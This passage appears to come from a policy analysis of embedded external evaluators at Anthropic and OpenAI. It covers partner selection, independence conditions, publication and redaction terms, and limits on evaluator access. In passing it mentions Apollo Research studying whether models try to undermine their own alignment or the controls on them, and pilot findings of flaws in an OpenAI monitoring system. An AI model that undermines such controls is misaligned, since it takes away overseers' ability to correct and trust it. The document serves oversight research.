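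Anthropic named its first partner within a week of the pledge. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will red-team models and test safeguards, among other work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work but wants pooled or government funding in the long term, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published minimum conditions for independence. Under those conditions, an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. A standard table of independence weights could start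 from these conditions.

Control over publication has been harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, saying that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over full reports but redacts confidential information.

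#### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI had tried a small version in the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had.

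On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. At 160 hours a month each, that would be 3,840 hours, nearly four times Mehta's floor if every hour had full weight. But some of this time will go to reading training records and monitoring data, which isn't red-teaming. Mehta's access levels also cover only what testers can do with the model, not their access to staff or documents.

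Apollo's publication terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

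Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which staff the teams speak to. OpenAI has also said that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI's control over which staff are interviewed may be the biggest of these problems for checking hours, because an evaluator who wants to know whether 1,200 internal hours were actually worked needs to choose which testers to interview.

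The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how much evaluators can miss even when they work on site. Reuters reports that OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days and eventually gave them six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. A fingerprint for every log entry would have let them check whether any recorded entries were missing, but not whether OpenAI had logged everything.

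#### Residents from a rival state

Current evaluators work under agreements with the developers, and a rival government would have little reason to trust their findings. It could ask to send its own staff. But Reuters reports that companies already worry about evaluators taking secrets to domestic competitors, and have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. The companies would presumably resist a foreign government's staff far more strongly.

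A compromise would be a joint team from neutral countries, which could see the records but report only agreed facts to the other side. Its report could resemble the attestation for European bank tests and list dates, weighted hours, access levels and the fingerprint of the tested model, but no jailbreaks. The team would need the right to choose whom it interviewed and to report any refusal. It would also need a guaranteed term, so that a developer couldn't dismiss it. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Inspectors with a guaranteed term would have less reason for such caution.
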